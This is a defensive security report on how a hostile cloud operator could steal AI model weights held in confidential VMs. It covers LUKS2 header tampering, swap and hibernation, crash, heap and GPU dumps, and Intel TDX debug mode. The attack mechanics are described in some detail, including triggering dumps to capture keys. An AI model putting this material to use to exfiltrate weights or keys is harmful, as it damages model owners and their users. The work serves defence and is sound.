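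The transfer is easier to notice. NVIDIA's test set-up restricts the guest's outgoing connections to the attestation and key services and a few approved addresses, which would stop an attacker from uploading the model directly to another address. An attacker who controls the server can still send out the weights disguised as answers to requests. If the gateway limits the server's total output to 1 MB per second, which is more than enough for text, sending all 140 GB takes about 39 hours, and sending a four-bit copy takes nearly 10.

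## LUKS2 disks in confidential VMs: swap, scratch space and other plaintext on storage

If a guest saves its decrypted model to a virtual disk, the weights are stored on the cloud operator's hardware, and only disk encryption keeps them secret. On October 30, 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described a flaw in eight confidential computing systems that let the operator turn off this encryption without causing an error in the guest.

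All eight systems used LUKS2, the current version of the LUKS disk format. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* identifies them as Contrast and Constellation from Edgeless Systems, Fortanix's Salmiac, Phala Network's dstack, Flashbots' tdx-init, Oasis Protocol's ROFL, Cosmian VM and Secret Network's VM software. Confidential Containers had the same weakness in code that it did not yet use in production.

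### What a LUKS2 header contains

A LUKS2 disk starts with a header, and the encrypted data follows it. The header has three parts that matter here:

- Keyslots, each with a copy of the volume key, which encrypts the data. A passphrase or similar secret encrypts each copy. In a confidential VM, a program supplies the passphrase.
- Settings in readable text, which name the active keyslots, the cipher for each keyslot and the cipher for the data.
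- A hash of the volume key. Cryptsetup, the usual tool for opening LUKS disks, uses it to check that the passphrase produced the right key.

The LUKS2 header has a checksum to detect accidental damage but nothing to detect deliberate changes. Anyone who can write to the disk can change a setting and calculate a new checksum. Wichelmann, Wilke and Eisenbarth of the University of Lübeck had reported this to the cryptsetup project years earlier, in *Unsigned header allows attacker to choose vulnerable AES implementation*.

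This matters less on a stolen laptop, the kind of case LUKS was built for. *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (2026) notes that disk encryption has no widely accepted threat model and protects data only while the system is off. A confidential VM gets its disk from the party it has to keep out, which can change the disk at any time.

### How an altered header turned encryption off

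LUKS2 supports a null cipher, which returns data unchanged. Administrators sometimes use it to create an empty container that they will encrypt later. Trail of Bits found that an attacker could apply it in two places.

If the keyslot uses the null cipher, any passphrase opens the disk. An attacker can build such a disk and choose its volume key without knowing any of the guest's secrets.

To set the null cipher on the data, the attacker needs a header from a disk the guest encrypted earlier. The attacker changes only the data cipher and leaves the keyslot intact, so the guest's real passphrase still opens the keyslot and the hash of the volume key still matches. The guest then writes plaintext to the disk.

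The guest software accepted these disks because it treated any disk that opened successfully as encrypted. Miggo's *GHSA f5p4 p5q5 jv3h*, a copy of Contrast's advisory, explains that if Kubernetes supplied a disk with a LUKS header, Contrast's initializer assumed that the pod had restarted and that it had encrypted the disk on an earlier run. The initializer then tried its key and, if the disk opened, treated it as protected.

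The attack requires write access to the disk but no passphrase or guest login. The attacker supplies a disk with a fresh file system and collects everything the guest writes to it. Data already on the disk stays encrypted, because the null cipher would return the old ciphertext unchanged. In dstack's case, the guest's writes included keys for WireGuard, which encrypts network connections, according to the project's advisory, *GHSA jxq2 hpw3 m5wf*. If a guest decrypted the 140 GB example model to such a disk, the operator would have all the plaintext weights without any unusual network traffic.

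The attacker can also fill the disk with files of their choice, which might let them take over programs in the guest. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025) therefore rates the threat to Constellation's integrity as high, but it gives the flaw an overall severity of only 6 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the machine. Lowering the score for that reason makes little sense, because Constellation is meant to keep out attackers with those privileges. Trail of Bits knew of no real attacks.

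### What cryptsetup 2.8.1 fixed

Cryptsetup 2.8.1 and later open a keyslot with a null cipher only when given an empty passphrase, according to the release notes. A confidential guest uses a non-empty passphrase, so it now rejects a disk whose keyslot has been changed to use a null cipher.

The project had made the same change to the older LUKS1 format a decade earlier, after a security bulletin from Qubes, an operating system built around isolation. Cryptsetup's *v1.6.8 ReleaseNotes* warned that LUKS "provides only confidentiality" in this situation and that well-configured systems should add integrity protection. LUKS2 came later and did not have the restriction.

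Cryptsetup 2.8.1 still accepts a null cipher on the data, so an attacker who has seen one genuine header can still use that header against a guest whose developers have updated cryptsetup but made no other fix. The maintainers told Trail of Bits that null ciphers are important for backward compatibility and that LUKS is not meant to provide integrity in this setting.

Cryptsetup 2.8.1 appears to have been released in August 2025, not in October as Trail of Bits' timeline states. The project's commit log (Cryptsetup, 2025) dates the fix to August 18 and the release to August 19, and SUSE's *Package Release Info* shows that the Linux distributor packaged it two days later. The partial fix had been public for ten weeks when Trail of Bits explained the attack.

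GitLab's *GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h* (2025) lists Contrast 1.12.1, which adopted cryptsetup 2.8.1, as the fixed version. Contrast did not check the header until 1.13.0. Version 1.12.1 also still printed the workload secret to the log. Contrast derives the disk's key from that secret, so an owner who installed 1.12.1 would have closed one route to the disk but left the log as another.

### How a guest can check the header

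A guest that checks the header has to copy it from the disk into its own memory and open the disk with that copy. Otherwise the host could present a good header during the check and replace it before cryptsetup reads it again. Trail of Bits describes three ways to check the copy.

| Check | How it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication code | The guest stores a code calculated from the header and a secret key, and any change to the header makes the code wrong | An old header still matches its old code |
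| Validation of settings | The guest accepts only listed values, such as one keyslot and a specific cipher | It misses any dangerous setting that the list does not cover |
| Measurement | The guest adds a hash of the settings to its attestation evidence, and the key broker decides whether to release the key | The broker's policy has to list the approved settings |

Trail of Bits recommends the authentication code, which Flashbots and Fortanix adopted. Constellation, dstack, Oasis, Cosmian and Secret Network validate the settings, which also works with customers' existing disks.

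A list of permitted settings has to cover more than the null cipher. Openwall (2022) describes CVE-2021-4122, in which an attacker altered the header to look as if a crash had interrupted decryption. When a legitimate user next opened the disk, the recovery routine decrypted part of it without a visible warning. Unlike the null cipher, this attack exposed data already on the disk. Wichelmann and colleagues changed a setting so that Linux used a software version of AES, the usual cipher, instead of the processor's built-in one. The software version looks up values in tables, and a host that observes the processor's cache can work out the key from the pattern of lookups. The disk remains correctly encrypted, so the owner would notice only some loss of speed.

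A sound header also doesn't protect the data blocks from changes. The default cipher mode in LUKS2 hides the blocks' contents but does not reveal whether the host has altered them. Edgeless Systems recommends authenticated encryption, which detects altered blocks, for all storage outside the guest, and Contrast has offered integrity protection for its disks since version 1.13.0. Authenticated encryption does not stop a rollback, in which the host restores an old copy of the disk whose authentication codes are still valid. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could use a rollback to restore model weights with a known back door. Preventing rollbacks requires a trusted counter outside the machine.

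Sommer and colleagues also measured how disk encryption affects read speed. Their confidential VM read 6.56 GB per second from an unencrypted disk, 4.10 GB with ordinary LUKS encryption and 4.11 GB with an integrity check added. At those speeds, reading the example model takes 21 seconds unencrypted and 34 seconds with either form of LUKS. Since the integrity check has almost no effect on read speed in a confidential VM, there is little reason to leave it off for a disk with model weights.

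### Why key brokers should refuse older versions

Trail of Bits advises anyone who checks attestation evidence to reject versions from before the patches. Because cryptsetup is part of the guest image, a key broker that still accepts the old image's hash lets the operator start the vulnerable version, as with the Kata file-copying flaw, but with an altered disk attached.

The broker's policy should also require images to check the header as well as run cryptsetup 2.8.1, since that version still opens a disk with a null data cipher. Withdrawing approval of the old image's hash prevents guests that still use it from getting a key when they restart, so the owner has to upgrade them first.

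### Where data leaves the VM's protection

A correctly encrypted data disk protects only what the guest writes to it. The operating system also copies memory to storage, possibly to a different disk or partition.

Memory encryption protects everything in the guest's private memory, but the host can read any data that the guest's kernel copies into a bounce buffer. The Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* explains that Linux forces confidential VMs to use these buffers for all device transfers that bypass the processor. The driver for a confidential GPU encrypts data before this copy, but an ordinary disk driver does not, so disk encryption has to do it inside the guest.

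The page cache is on the protected side of this boundary. When a program reads a file, the cached pages match the disk, so Linux can discard them when it needs memory. When a program writes a file, the new contents are at first only in the cache, and Linux usually writes them to the disk within about half a minute. A program that creates a plaintext file and deletes it a second later may leave nothing on the disk, but this is not reliable, because a shortage of memory or an explicit request can trigger the write immediately.

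The table lists the main ways memory contents reach storage. Where memory encryption gives no protection, the data is safe only if the guest encrypted it first.

| Copy | What it can contain | Protected by the VM's memory encryption? |
|---|---|---|
| Page cache | Files that programs have read or written | Yes |
| File after write-back, including temporary files | Anything a program put in the file | No |
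| Swap inside the guest | Process memory and tmpfs files | No |
| Hibernation image | Nearly all the guest's main memory in use | No |
| Process checkpoint | The memory of one program | Only while the file is in memory |
| Host's snapshot of guest memory | Ciphertext | Yes |
| Host's snapshot of the guest's disk | Whatever the guest wrote | No |

### What Provos found in swap

When memory runs short, Linux picks pages that programs have not used recently, writes them to swap on disk and reuses the memory. A weight key is a likely candidate, because a server may use it once at start-up and never touch that page again. Decrypted weights in a tmpfs can also be swapped out. Linux does not swap out pages cached from an ordinary file, since it can read them from the file again.

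For *Encrypting Virtual Memory* (2000), Provos examined the swap partitions of several machines at the University of Michigan. He found login passwords, passphrases for the encryption program PGP, keys for remote login, emails and command histories. He also found his own current password and older ones he had not used for months. The users had done nothing to save any of this, and closing the programs had not removed it.

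Provos built a system for OpenBSD that encrypts pages before writing them to swap. It divides the swap area into 512 KB sections and gives each one a random key that exists only in memory. When no program needs any page in a section, the system deletes the key, making the whole section unreadable. He preferred this to overwriting old pages, which takes extra disk writes and fails if someone cuts the power first. Overwriting protects even less against a cloud operator, who can copy each block as it arrives.

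The slowdown from encryption depended on how much the machine was swapping. On a 333 MHz processor with 128 MB of memory, a test that filled and reread 200 MB ran about 14% slower with encryption. A version that only wrote to memory ran 26 to 36% slower, mainly because the system needed extra memory for the encrypted pages and therefore swapped more. In a more realistic test, enlarging and rotating an image with encryption took 180 seconds instead of 169 at one size, but 276 instead of 179 at a slightly larger one.

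Encryption is now far faster. Provos's machine encrypted 8.9 MB per second, and Sommer and colleagues measured 5.98 GB per second for the Linux kernel's AES in a confidential VM, more than 600 times as much. The extra memory needed for encrypted pages may still matter on a machine that is already short of memory.

### Hibernation, snapshots, checkpoints and temporary files

A hibernating system writes its memory to disk and switches off so that it can resume later. Some cloud platforms can ask a guest to hibernate. The guest's kernel reads its memory as plaintext, so the image it writes to disk is also plaintext unless the kernel encrypts it. The image can include the weight key, any weights in main memory and the keys of open encrypted disks. The LUKS suspend command is supposed to remove a disk's key from memory, but according to Cryptsetup, a copy could remain in some situations before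 version 2.8.7.

The host, rather than the guest, makes VM snapshots. A snapshot of an ordinary VM can include readable memory, but the host can copy at most ciphertext from a confidential VM's memory. The host can still snapshot the virtual disk at any time. If the guest swaps a key to an unencrypted disk and later turns swap off, a snapshot taken in between still contains the key.

Checkpoint tools save a running program to files so that it can resume later, perhaps on another machine. (These files are different from the weights saved during training, which AI developers also call checkpoints.) The tools run inside the guest and can read the program's plaintext memory. One that also saves the GPU's memory would write the full set of weights to its files. Core dumps contain much the same data, but the system writes them when a program crashes.

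Temporary files are the most ordinary source of these leaks. A library may create one to unpack an archive or convert a file, and the programmer calling it may not know. Whether the file reaches the host depends on where the guest keeps its temporary directory. Contrast puts each container's root file system in encrypted memory, so a temporary file there stays protected unless the guest swaps it out. If the directory is on an attached volume, the file's protection depends on that volume's encryption. Deleting the file removes its name from the directory but usually leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it.

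### The Kubernetes rules on swap

By default, Kubernetes' node agent, the kubelet, does not start on a Linux machine where swap is on. An administrator can override this. According to Kubernetes' *Swap memory management*, the default setting, NoSwap, then prevents pods from using swap, but programs outside them, including the kubelet itself, still can.

The alternative, LimitedSwap, allows swap for all pods except high-priority pods, pods with no memory settings and pods whose memory requests equal their limits. Each container in the remaining pods can use a share of the swap space equal to the share of the machine's memory it requests. A container that requests 300 GB on a machine with 1,500 GB of RAM and 100 GB of available swap could have up to 20 GB of its memory on disk. An owner can keep a container out of swap by setting its memory request equal to its limit.

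Kubernetes stores Secret volumes and other memory-backed volumes in a tmpfs, which it now mounts with the noswap option. Linux has officially supported this option since version 6.3, and some distributors have added it to older kernels. If the kernel doesn't support it, the kubelet logs a warning and continues. Kubernetes' *Security For Linux Nodes* confirms that these volumes can then end up on disk. Kubernetes recommends encrypted swap but leaves the setup to the administrator. Talos, an operating system made for Kubernetes, has swap off by default, and its developer, Sidero Labs, also recommends encrypting swap if it is turned on.

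These rules protect only the file in the volume. Once a program reads the key, its ordinary process memory holds another copy. A Secret delivered as an environment variable is in that memory from the start.

In Confidential Containers, the kubelet runs on the host and the pod has its own kernel, so the kubelet's test for noswap covers only the host's kernel. The operator can read an ordinary Secret on the host even if it never reaches a disk. Whether a sealed secret can be swapped to disk depends on the guest's swap settings, which the owner has to configure in the guest image. In Constellation, whole Kubernetes nodes run as confidential VMs, so the kubelet's rules apply inside them.

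### How well the defences work

A program can use the mlock system call to tell the kernel not to swap certain pages of memory to disk. Provos objected that developers would have to rewrite programs and work out which parts of memory contain secrets, and that locking large areas slows down the rest of the system. The slowdown hardly matters for a 32-byte key, but developers would still have to rewrite programs and track down secrets, because libraries copy the key outside the locked page. Hibernation also saves locked pages in its image.

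A tmpfs mounted with noswap suits temporary files and decrypted weights, and needs no changes to the program. Its contents must fit in memory; otherwise the kernel may kill a process, possibly the inference server, to free some. Hibernation can still write these files to disk.

Encrypting swap with a throwaway key protects secrets without anyone having to locate them in advance. The guest generates the key at start-up and never stores it, so the swap area becomes unreadable when the VM ends. Provos (2000) gives seized machines as his main reason for encrypting swap, and a throwaway key works well in that case. However, a cloud operator can also tamper with swap while the guest is running. The usual encryption mode doesn't stop the operator from replacing a swapped page with an earlier version of it, which the guest would decrypt without error. SEV-SNP's memory integrity protection doesn't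 cover pages on disk.

Turning swap off avoids the problem. Provos thought this impractical in general, because many programs need more memory than the machine has. It is more practical on an inference server, because the owner knows the model's size and can give the guest enough memory for it. Hibernation is also of little use in such a guest. The owner can leave it out of the kernel, or disable it with a start-up option and include that option in the measurement so that the operator cannot change it unnoticed.

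If decrypted weights must be written to disk, a throwaway key also avoids the flaw in LUKS2 headers. The guest can generate a new key at each start and take the cipher settings from its own measured image, so the disk needs no header whose settings the operator could alter. However, after every restart the guest must again request the weight key from the key broker and decrypt the model.

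## The Storm-0558 investigation: keys in crash dumps

A key can leak when a program crashes, even if the owner has encrypted the disks and turned off swap. Operating systems can save a crashed program's memory to a file, called a core dump or crash dump, so that a developer can find the fault. If the program held a key when it crashed, the file probably contains it. Developers copy these files between machines and attach them to bug reports, often without knowing what is in them.

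The best-known suspected case involves Microsoft. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, thought to work for the Chinese state, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's login service uses such keys to sign tokens, which prove to a mail server that a user has logged in. With the key, the group could make valid tokens for other people without their passwords. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's checks let the group use it to open business and government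 accounts too.

### Microsoft's account of September 2023

Microsoft keeps its signing keys on an isolated production network, so it had to explain how one got out. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described this sequence:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump.
2. Microsoft's crash dumps are supposed to leave out keys. A race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events, allowed the signing key to remain in this one, and Microsoft's systems did not detect it.
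3. The company moved the dump, which it believed contained no keys, to a debugging environment on its corporate network, which is connected to the internet.
4. Tools that scan for credentials missed the key.
5. Storm-0558 compromised the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment, and took the dump.

Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough. It called its explanation "the most probable mechanism" but also wrote that its technical investigation had concluded. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* presented the explanation as the result of that investigation, and the site added a correction seven months later.

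### The correction and the review

On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the top of its post, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft did not prohibit moving dumps out at the time, and now said only that it "could have happened". It has since banned the practice.

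Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023. It corrected the post four months later, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had at first described the errors as "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought the company had found the cause could not judge whether the weakness still existed. By the end of the review, Microsoft had 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider at the key's creation and a quantum computer that could break the encryption, but it had not confirmed any of them.

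| Part of the account | Status in spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 had the 2016 key and forged tokens with it | Established |
| The signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a dump | Stated by Microsoft and not withdrawn |
| The dump contained the key | No evidence |
| Someone moved that dump to the debugging environment | Possible under the rules of the time, but no evidence |
| Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's account in 2021 | Established, according to Microsoft |
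| The group obtained the key through that account | Hypothesis, with no direct evidence |

The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought the networking company Affirmed Networks in 2020. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device, which then received access to the corporate network. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the attackers used malware that steals login tokens. Microsoft links this intrusion to the 2023 one mainly because it knows of no other time the group entered its network. In March 2024, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that an operational error had let the key out and that the group had found it in a debugging environment. But the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft no longer considered a crash dump more likely than the other explanations.

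The case therefore leaves open whether a crash dump leaked the key, although people often cite it as proof that one did. Such a leak was hard to rule out because Microsoft's rules had allowed dumps to leave the secure environment, its scanners had gaps and its logs had expired. A model owner with no record of which dumps exist and who copied them would have the same difficulty.

Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021 but postponed this, then stopped replacing consumer signing keys altogether after a manual replacement caused a major outage. Attackers could therefore still use a key that leaked in 2021 to forge tokens in 2023. Microsoft ended the attack by invalidating the key, which an owner cannot do with a leaked weight key. A signing key can also stay inside a dedicated hardware device that signs tokens on request, but such devices are too slow to decrypt 140 GB of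 weights, so a weight key normally has to enter the guest's memory.

### What each kind of dump contains

When a process crashes on Linux, the kernel copies the process's memory to a file or passes it to a program called a core-dump handler. According to the security company Qualys (2025), Ubuntu uses Apport as its handler, while Fedora and recent versions of Red Hat Enterprise Linux use systemd-coredump.

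| Kind | Written by | Usual contents | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump | The operating system | Most of the process's memory | Keys, and weights in the server's own buffers |
| Minidump | Windows, or a crash reporter that comes with the program | Processor registers, a list of loaded libraries and the stacks, which hold the working data of functions in progress | A key in use at the time of the crash |
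| Heap dump | A language runtime, such as Java's | The objects the program has created, with their field names | Keys and passwords, often labelled |
| GPU core dump | NVIDIA's driver | The state of the GPU and, by default, its memory | Weights |

A developer can set a minidump to include the process's whole memory, which makes it as dangerous as a core dump. An operating system crash can produce a dump of the entire machine's memory.

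Whether a core dump includes the weights depends partly on how the server loaded them. By default, Linux leaves out pages that a program mapped from an ordinary file and did not change, so most of the 140 GB stays out of the dump if the inference server maps its weight file. If the server instead reads the file into its own buffers and still holds them when it crashes, the dump includes the weights. The key is in ordinary process memory either way. Handlers often limit a dump's size, but even a small dump has room for a 32-byte key.

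Many programs send crash reports to their developers automatically. Windows can send them to Microsoft, and application developers often use commercial services that collect minidumps and group similar crashes. Apport gathers stack traces, logs and package information into a report for developers. Security Affairs' *Two Linux flaws can lead to the disclosure of sensitive data* notes that these reports can include personal or system data.

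A library inside the inference server may contain a crash reporter that the model owner does not know about. Its uploads bypass the agent policy, as tracing data does. A rule that limits outgoing connections to approved addresses blocks these uploads unless the reporting service is on the list.

### The flaws in Apport and systemd-coredump

A dump that stays on the machine is safe only if unauthorized users cannot read it. Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (May 2025) described flaws that let an ordinary user read the dumps of programs with higher privileges.

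Some Linux programs run with administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them, for example to check a password. If one crashes, only the administrator should be able to read the dump. The crash handlers Apport and systemd-coredump set access to the dump by checking the crashed process, which they identified by its process ID. An attacker could crash the program and quickly replace it with a harmless process that had the same ID. The handler then checked the harmless process and let the attacker read the crashed program's memory. In tests on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41, Qualys obtained password hashes, which an attacker can use to guess passwords offline.

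Another, simpler fault in systemd-coredump was that it did not check whether the kernel had marked a process's dump as readable by ordinary users. Some services start with administrator rights, load their secrets and then switch to an ordinary user's account. That user could crash the process and read everything it had loaded earlier. Qualys recovered half of the private key that OpenSSH, the remote login server, uses to identify the machine.

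Inference servers can follow the same pattern. Suppose a server starts as the administrator, reads the weight key and then switches to a restricted account. The switch limits what the server can do later but does not remove the key from its memory. An attacker who has taken over another process in that account could crash the server and, with the faulty handler, read the key from its dump.

Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, gave the flaws a severity score of 4.7 out of 10 (Galland, 2025, *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*). An attacker needs access to the machine, and the attack is complex. An inference guest normally has no ordinary users, so an outsider would first have to break into one of its programs. But the score understates the damage if the crashed process holds a weight key.

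The fix makes the handlers respect the kernel's mark and adds a kernel feature that gives them a reference to the crashed process itself instead of a number that another process can reuse. Administrators who could not update immediately could turn off dumps for all programs that change privileges. Until December 2022, a similar fault in systemd-coredump let users read the dumps of privileged programs they had started, without having to win a race. A handler runs with high privileges on every crash, so an owner who does not need one should leave it out of the guest image.

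### Volkswagen's heap dump

A program can also produce a dump without crashing. *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, a talk by the researchers Flüpke and Kreil at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress in December 2024, showed how an accessible heap dump had exposed the movements of Volkswagen's electric cars.

The application used Spring, a popular framework for Java programs. Spring has diagnostic web addresses, one of which returns a heap dump of the program to whoever requests it. Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left this address enabled and reachable from the internet. Wiz's *Volkswagen data leak through Spring Boot Actuator misconfiguration* (2024) reports that the dump held working Amazon cloud credentials in plain text. Steevens's *Comment on the VW data breach* adds that it contained secrets for the company's identity service.

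The credentials gave access to 9.5 TB of data on 807,357 cars, including locations precise to about 10 centimetres for 468,721 of them. The researchers could also reach more than 600,000 customer records with names and email addresses. The data had been available for months, according to CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), a news agency report. Volkswagen said the leak did not affect passwords or payment data.

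Flüpke and Kreil show that they ran a standard tool to list the readable text in a file, then exchanged the credentials they found for access tokens. This is much simpler than the very complex, multi-stage procedure that Volkswagen told the magazine Der Spiegel was required. A key that decrypts model weights would take more work to find this way, because it is usually stored as 32 unlabelled bytes. But a heap dump keeps field names, so a key in a field called "modelKey" would be easy to find. Programs that use the AES cipher also tend to keep an expanded form of the key in memory, and search tools can recognise its mathematical structure.

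Flüpke and Kreil found that Volkswagen had forgotten to disable one of the compromised passwords during its clean-up. A heap dump can hold every secret the program has used recently, so the owner needs a full list of those secrets to know what to replace. For an inference server, that list would include the key that decrypts the weights, the credentials for the storage bucket and any private key for network connections.

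A confidential VM would not have prevented this leak, because the program itself sent the dump over its normal network connection.

### GPU core dumps

Core dumps from the main processor often omit the weights, but GPU core dumps can contain all of them. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, can save the state of a GPU when a program makes an error such as reading an invalid memory address. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* lists this feature as off by default. Once a developer turns it on, the dump by default includes every memory region the driver can access.

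A running inference server keeps its weights in global memory, NVIDIA's term for the large memory that all parts of the GPU can use. The dump copies this memory as plaintext, including all the weights and any other contents, such as data from users' current requests. A thief would still have to work out where each tensor begins. That would take some effort, but if the model's architecture is known, the sizes and order of the tensors give a good start.

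In *CUDA Core Dump*, debugging advice from the developers of vLLM, Kaichao You calls a full dump of a large model impractical because it takes up hundreds of gigabytes. He recommends leaving out global memory and several smaller regions to reduce the file size. The dump still shows which GPU function failed and where, and these settings also keep the model's weights out of it.

NVIDIA's description of the setting for global memory refers to "device-side global data that does not belong to any context", where a context is the memory and state of one program. Taken literally, the setting would leave a running server's weights in the dump. The wording is probably just imprecise, because elsewhere on the same page NVIDIA describes the "lightweight" option, which includes this setting, as omitting GPU memory. An owner can check by forcing a crash with a dummy model of realistic size. If the dump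 is nearly as large as the model, it contains the weights.

By default, CUDA saves the file in the program's current directory. In a container, the file may disappear when the container fails, so Kaichao You suggests that vLLM users save it in a persistent directory. That is sensible for ordinary debugging, but on a cluster run by someone else, the operator can often read persistent storage.

A GPU error can also expose the weight key. By default, CUDA makes the program on the main processor abort as well, which can produce an ordinary core dump. If the server decrypted its own weights, that dump might contain the key. Kaichao You found that the dump contained little of use for debugging GPU errors, but advises against using the NVIDIA setting that stops the program from aborting, because the program may then continue with corrupted data. Turning off core dumps in the operating system is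 safer.

CUDA does not write a GPU dump for some common failures, such as when a program runs out of GPU memory or the hardware fails. But a developer can allow dumps on demand, and Kaichao You uses these in *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* to study programs that hang instead of crashing. NVIDIA leaves this option off by default too.

Environment variables are the main risk in a Kubernetes deployment. If a CUDA dump variable is set before the program starts using the GPU, it permanently overrides the program's own settings. This preserves the usual behaviour for developers who rely on the variables, but the model owner cannot prevent full dumps through the program's code alone. A cluster administrator who can add a variable to the pod could turn dumps on and choose where the files go. The agent policy therefore has to prevent changes to the container's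 environment variables.

A debugging variable left on is a more ordinary danger. vLLM's *Troubleshooting* reminds users to turn such variables off after debugging because they slow the system down. Kaichao You likewise advises against GPU dumps in production because checking for errors affects performance.

### Dumps inside a confidential VM

The host can copy only ciphertext from a confidential VM's memory, but the guest's own kernel and GPU driver run inside the protected area, so they can produce plaintext dumps. Whether those dumps leak secrets depends on where the guest puts them.

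A dump in a tmpfs or in Contrast's encrypted root file system stays in guest memory, and a 140 GB dump could use up enough of that memory to crash the rest of the guest. If the crashed program's current directory is on an attached volume, Linux may write the dump there, where only disk encryption protects it. A crash reporter can send the dump over the network, and an operator can fetch it directly if the agent policy allows them to run commands or copy files.

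As with swap, the host's dump settings do not apply inside a confidential pod, so the model owner has to disable dumps in the guest image. Attestation then covers the setting the guest starts with, but normally not a later change by a privileged program.

The operator may also be able to choose when a crash happens. Several signals make Linux end a program and write a core dump, unless the program handles them. If the agent policy allows requests to send such signals, the operator could trigger a dump just after the server receives its key. An operator who can send requests to the model could also look for one that crashes the server.

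GPU dumps remain a concern in confidential computing. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB*, the manual for its GPU debugger, says that debugging in confidential computing relies on a separate "devtools" mode. In a list of known issues, NVIDIA describes this debugging as unstable on newer drivers but says that core dumps should still work. An owner should assume that a production guest can write GPU dumps unless a test shows otherwise.

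### How well the defences work

Disabling dumps is the simplest and most reliable defence, if the owner does it in every place that can produce one. On Linux, a program can mark itself so that the kernel never dumps it, but it loses the mark when it replaces itself with another program. Owners also commonly set the maximum dump size to zero, but the kernel does not enforce this limit when it passes dumps to a handler, so the handler has to. Java heap dumps, GPU dumps and crash reporters each have their own settings. Without dumps, the owner may be unable to explain a crash that happens once a month and only under real traffic.

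Omitting chosen memory regions from a dump preserves some of that evidence. Linux lets a program mark pages for the kernel to omit. This works well for weights, which fill a few large areas that the server itself allocated. Keys are harder to exclude because a library may have copied the key to an unmarked page, or a function may have left it on the stack. As with locking pages against swap, the programmer has to know about every copy. A minidump contains little of the heap but includes the stacks, where a key may remain. Erasing the key after the model has loaded reduces the risk for every kind of dump, as long as no copy survives and the crash happens after the erasure.

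Microsoft relied on redacting its crash dumps and scanning them for keys. Nobody has shown that these measures failed on the stolen key, but Microsoft acknowledged in its correction that its scanning technology had limitations. Even a tool that searches for the exact key could miss a copy that is encoded differently, as in logs, or incomplete, like the half-key from OpenSSH. Leaking half of a 256-bit key that encrypts model weights is less serious, because the missing 128 bits are still far too many to guess.

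Encrypting dumps to an offline key protects the secrets in them without anyone having to find them. The owner creates a key pair, builds the public key into the measured guest image and keeps the private key on a machine with no network connection. The public key must come from the measured image, because an operator who could replace it with their own could decrypt the dumps. When a program crashes, the guest's handler encrypts the dump as it arrives from the kernel, before any of it reaches storage. The operator can store the file and send it to the owner but can't read it. FreeBSD has a similar feature for dumps of its own kernel.

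Encryption no longer protects a dump once the owner decrypts it for debugging. The engineer needs a machine with debugging tools, and if that machine is on the corporate network, the dump is exposed as it was in Microsoft's first account. The owner should examine dumps on an isolated machine, delete the plaintext afterwards and keep a record of access for as long as the weight key is in use. If a plaintext dump leaves that environment, it is safest to treat the weight key as stolen.

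Disabling full dumps and keeping a short error record is probably the best choice for a production server that holds valuable weights. NVIDIA offers a setting that logs the details of a GPU error without writing a dump. On the main processor, the equivalent is a crash report limited to permitted fields, which Meta uses in WhatsApp's Private Processing. If these records are not enough to find a fault, the owner can try to reproduce it with a dummy model and full dumps. For faults that appear only in production, encrypted dumps without the weights are a reasonable last resort.

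## The Intel TDX 1.5 review: debug mode, debug images and profilers

Hardware debug mode lets the host read a confidential VM's memory directly, whatever the guest's settings, so turning off core dumps in the guest image does not prevent it. Processor makers include the mode because developers otherwise have little chance of looking inside a confidential VM that fails to start. The host chooses the mode when it launches the VM. The attestation evidence records that choice, so a key broker can withhold the weight key from a VM in debug mode.

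In February 2026 Google and Intel published a security review of TDX that described a way around this protection. A malicious host could make a VM debuggable after it had passed attestation and received its secrets.

### How each platform reports debug mode

On Intel TDX, the evidence includes a 64-bit field of attributes. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of attributes. If any bit in the first group is set, the VM is untrusted. Intel has so far defined only one bit in this group, the debug flag, which gives the hypervisor access to the VM's private memory and processor state. The second group affects security in other ways and includes permission for live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine. The third group has no effect on security.

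AMD SEV-SNP has a similar bit in the guest policy, a set of launch options that appears in the signed attestation report. If the bit is on, the host can have the chip's security processor decrypt pages of the guest's memory. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs on AMD hardware, relies on checking this policy.

Debug mode exposes less in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated VMs that Amazon's customers split off from their own cloud servers. It lets the server that started the enclave read the enclave's console output, but not its memory. A key that the enclave's program prints at start-up would still leak.

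| Platform | What debug mode opens | How the evidence shows it | What the key-release policy must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Private memory and processor state | Debug bit in the attributes | The whole first group of attributes is zero |
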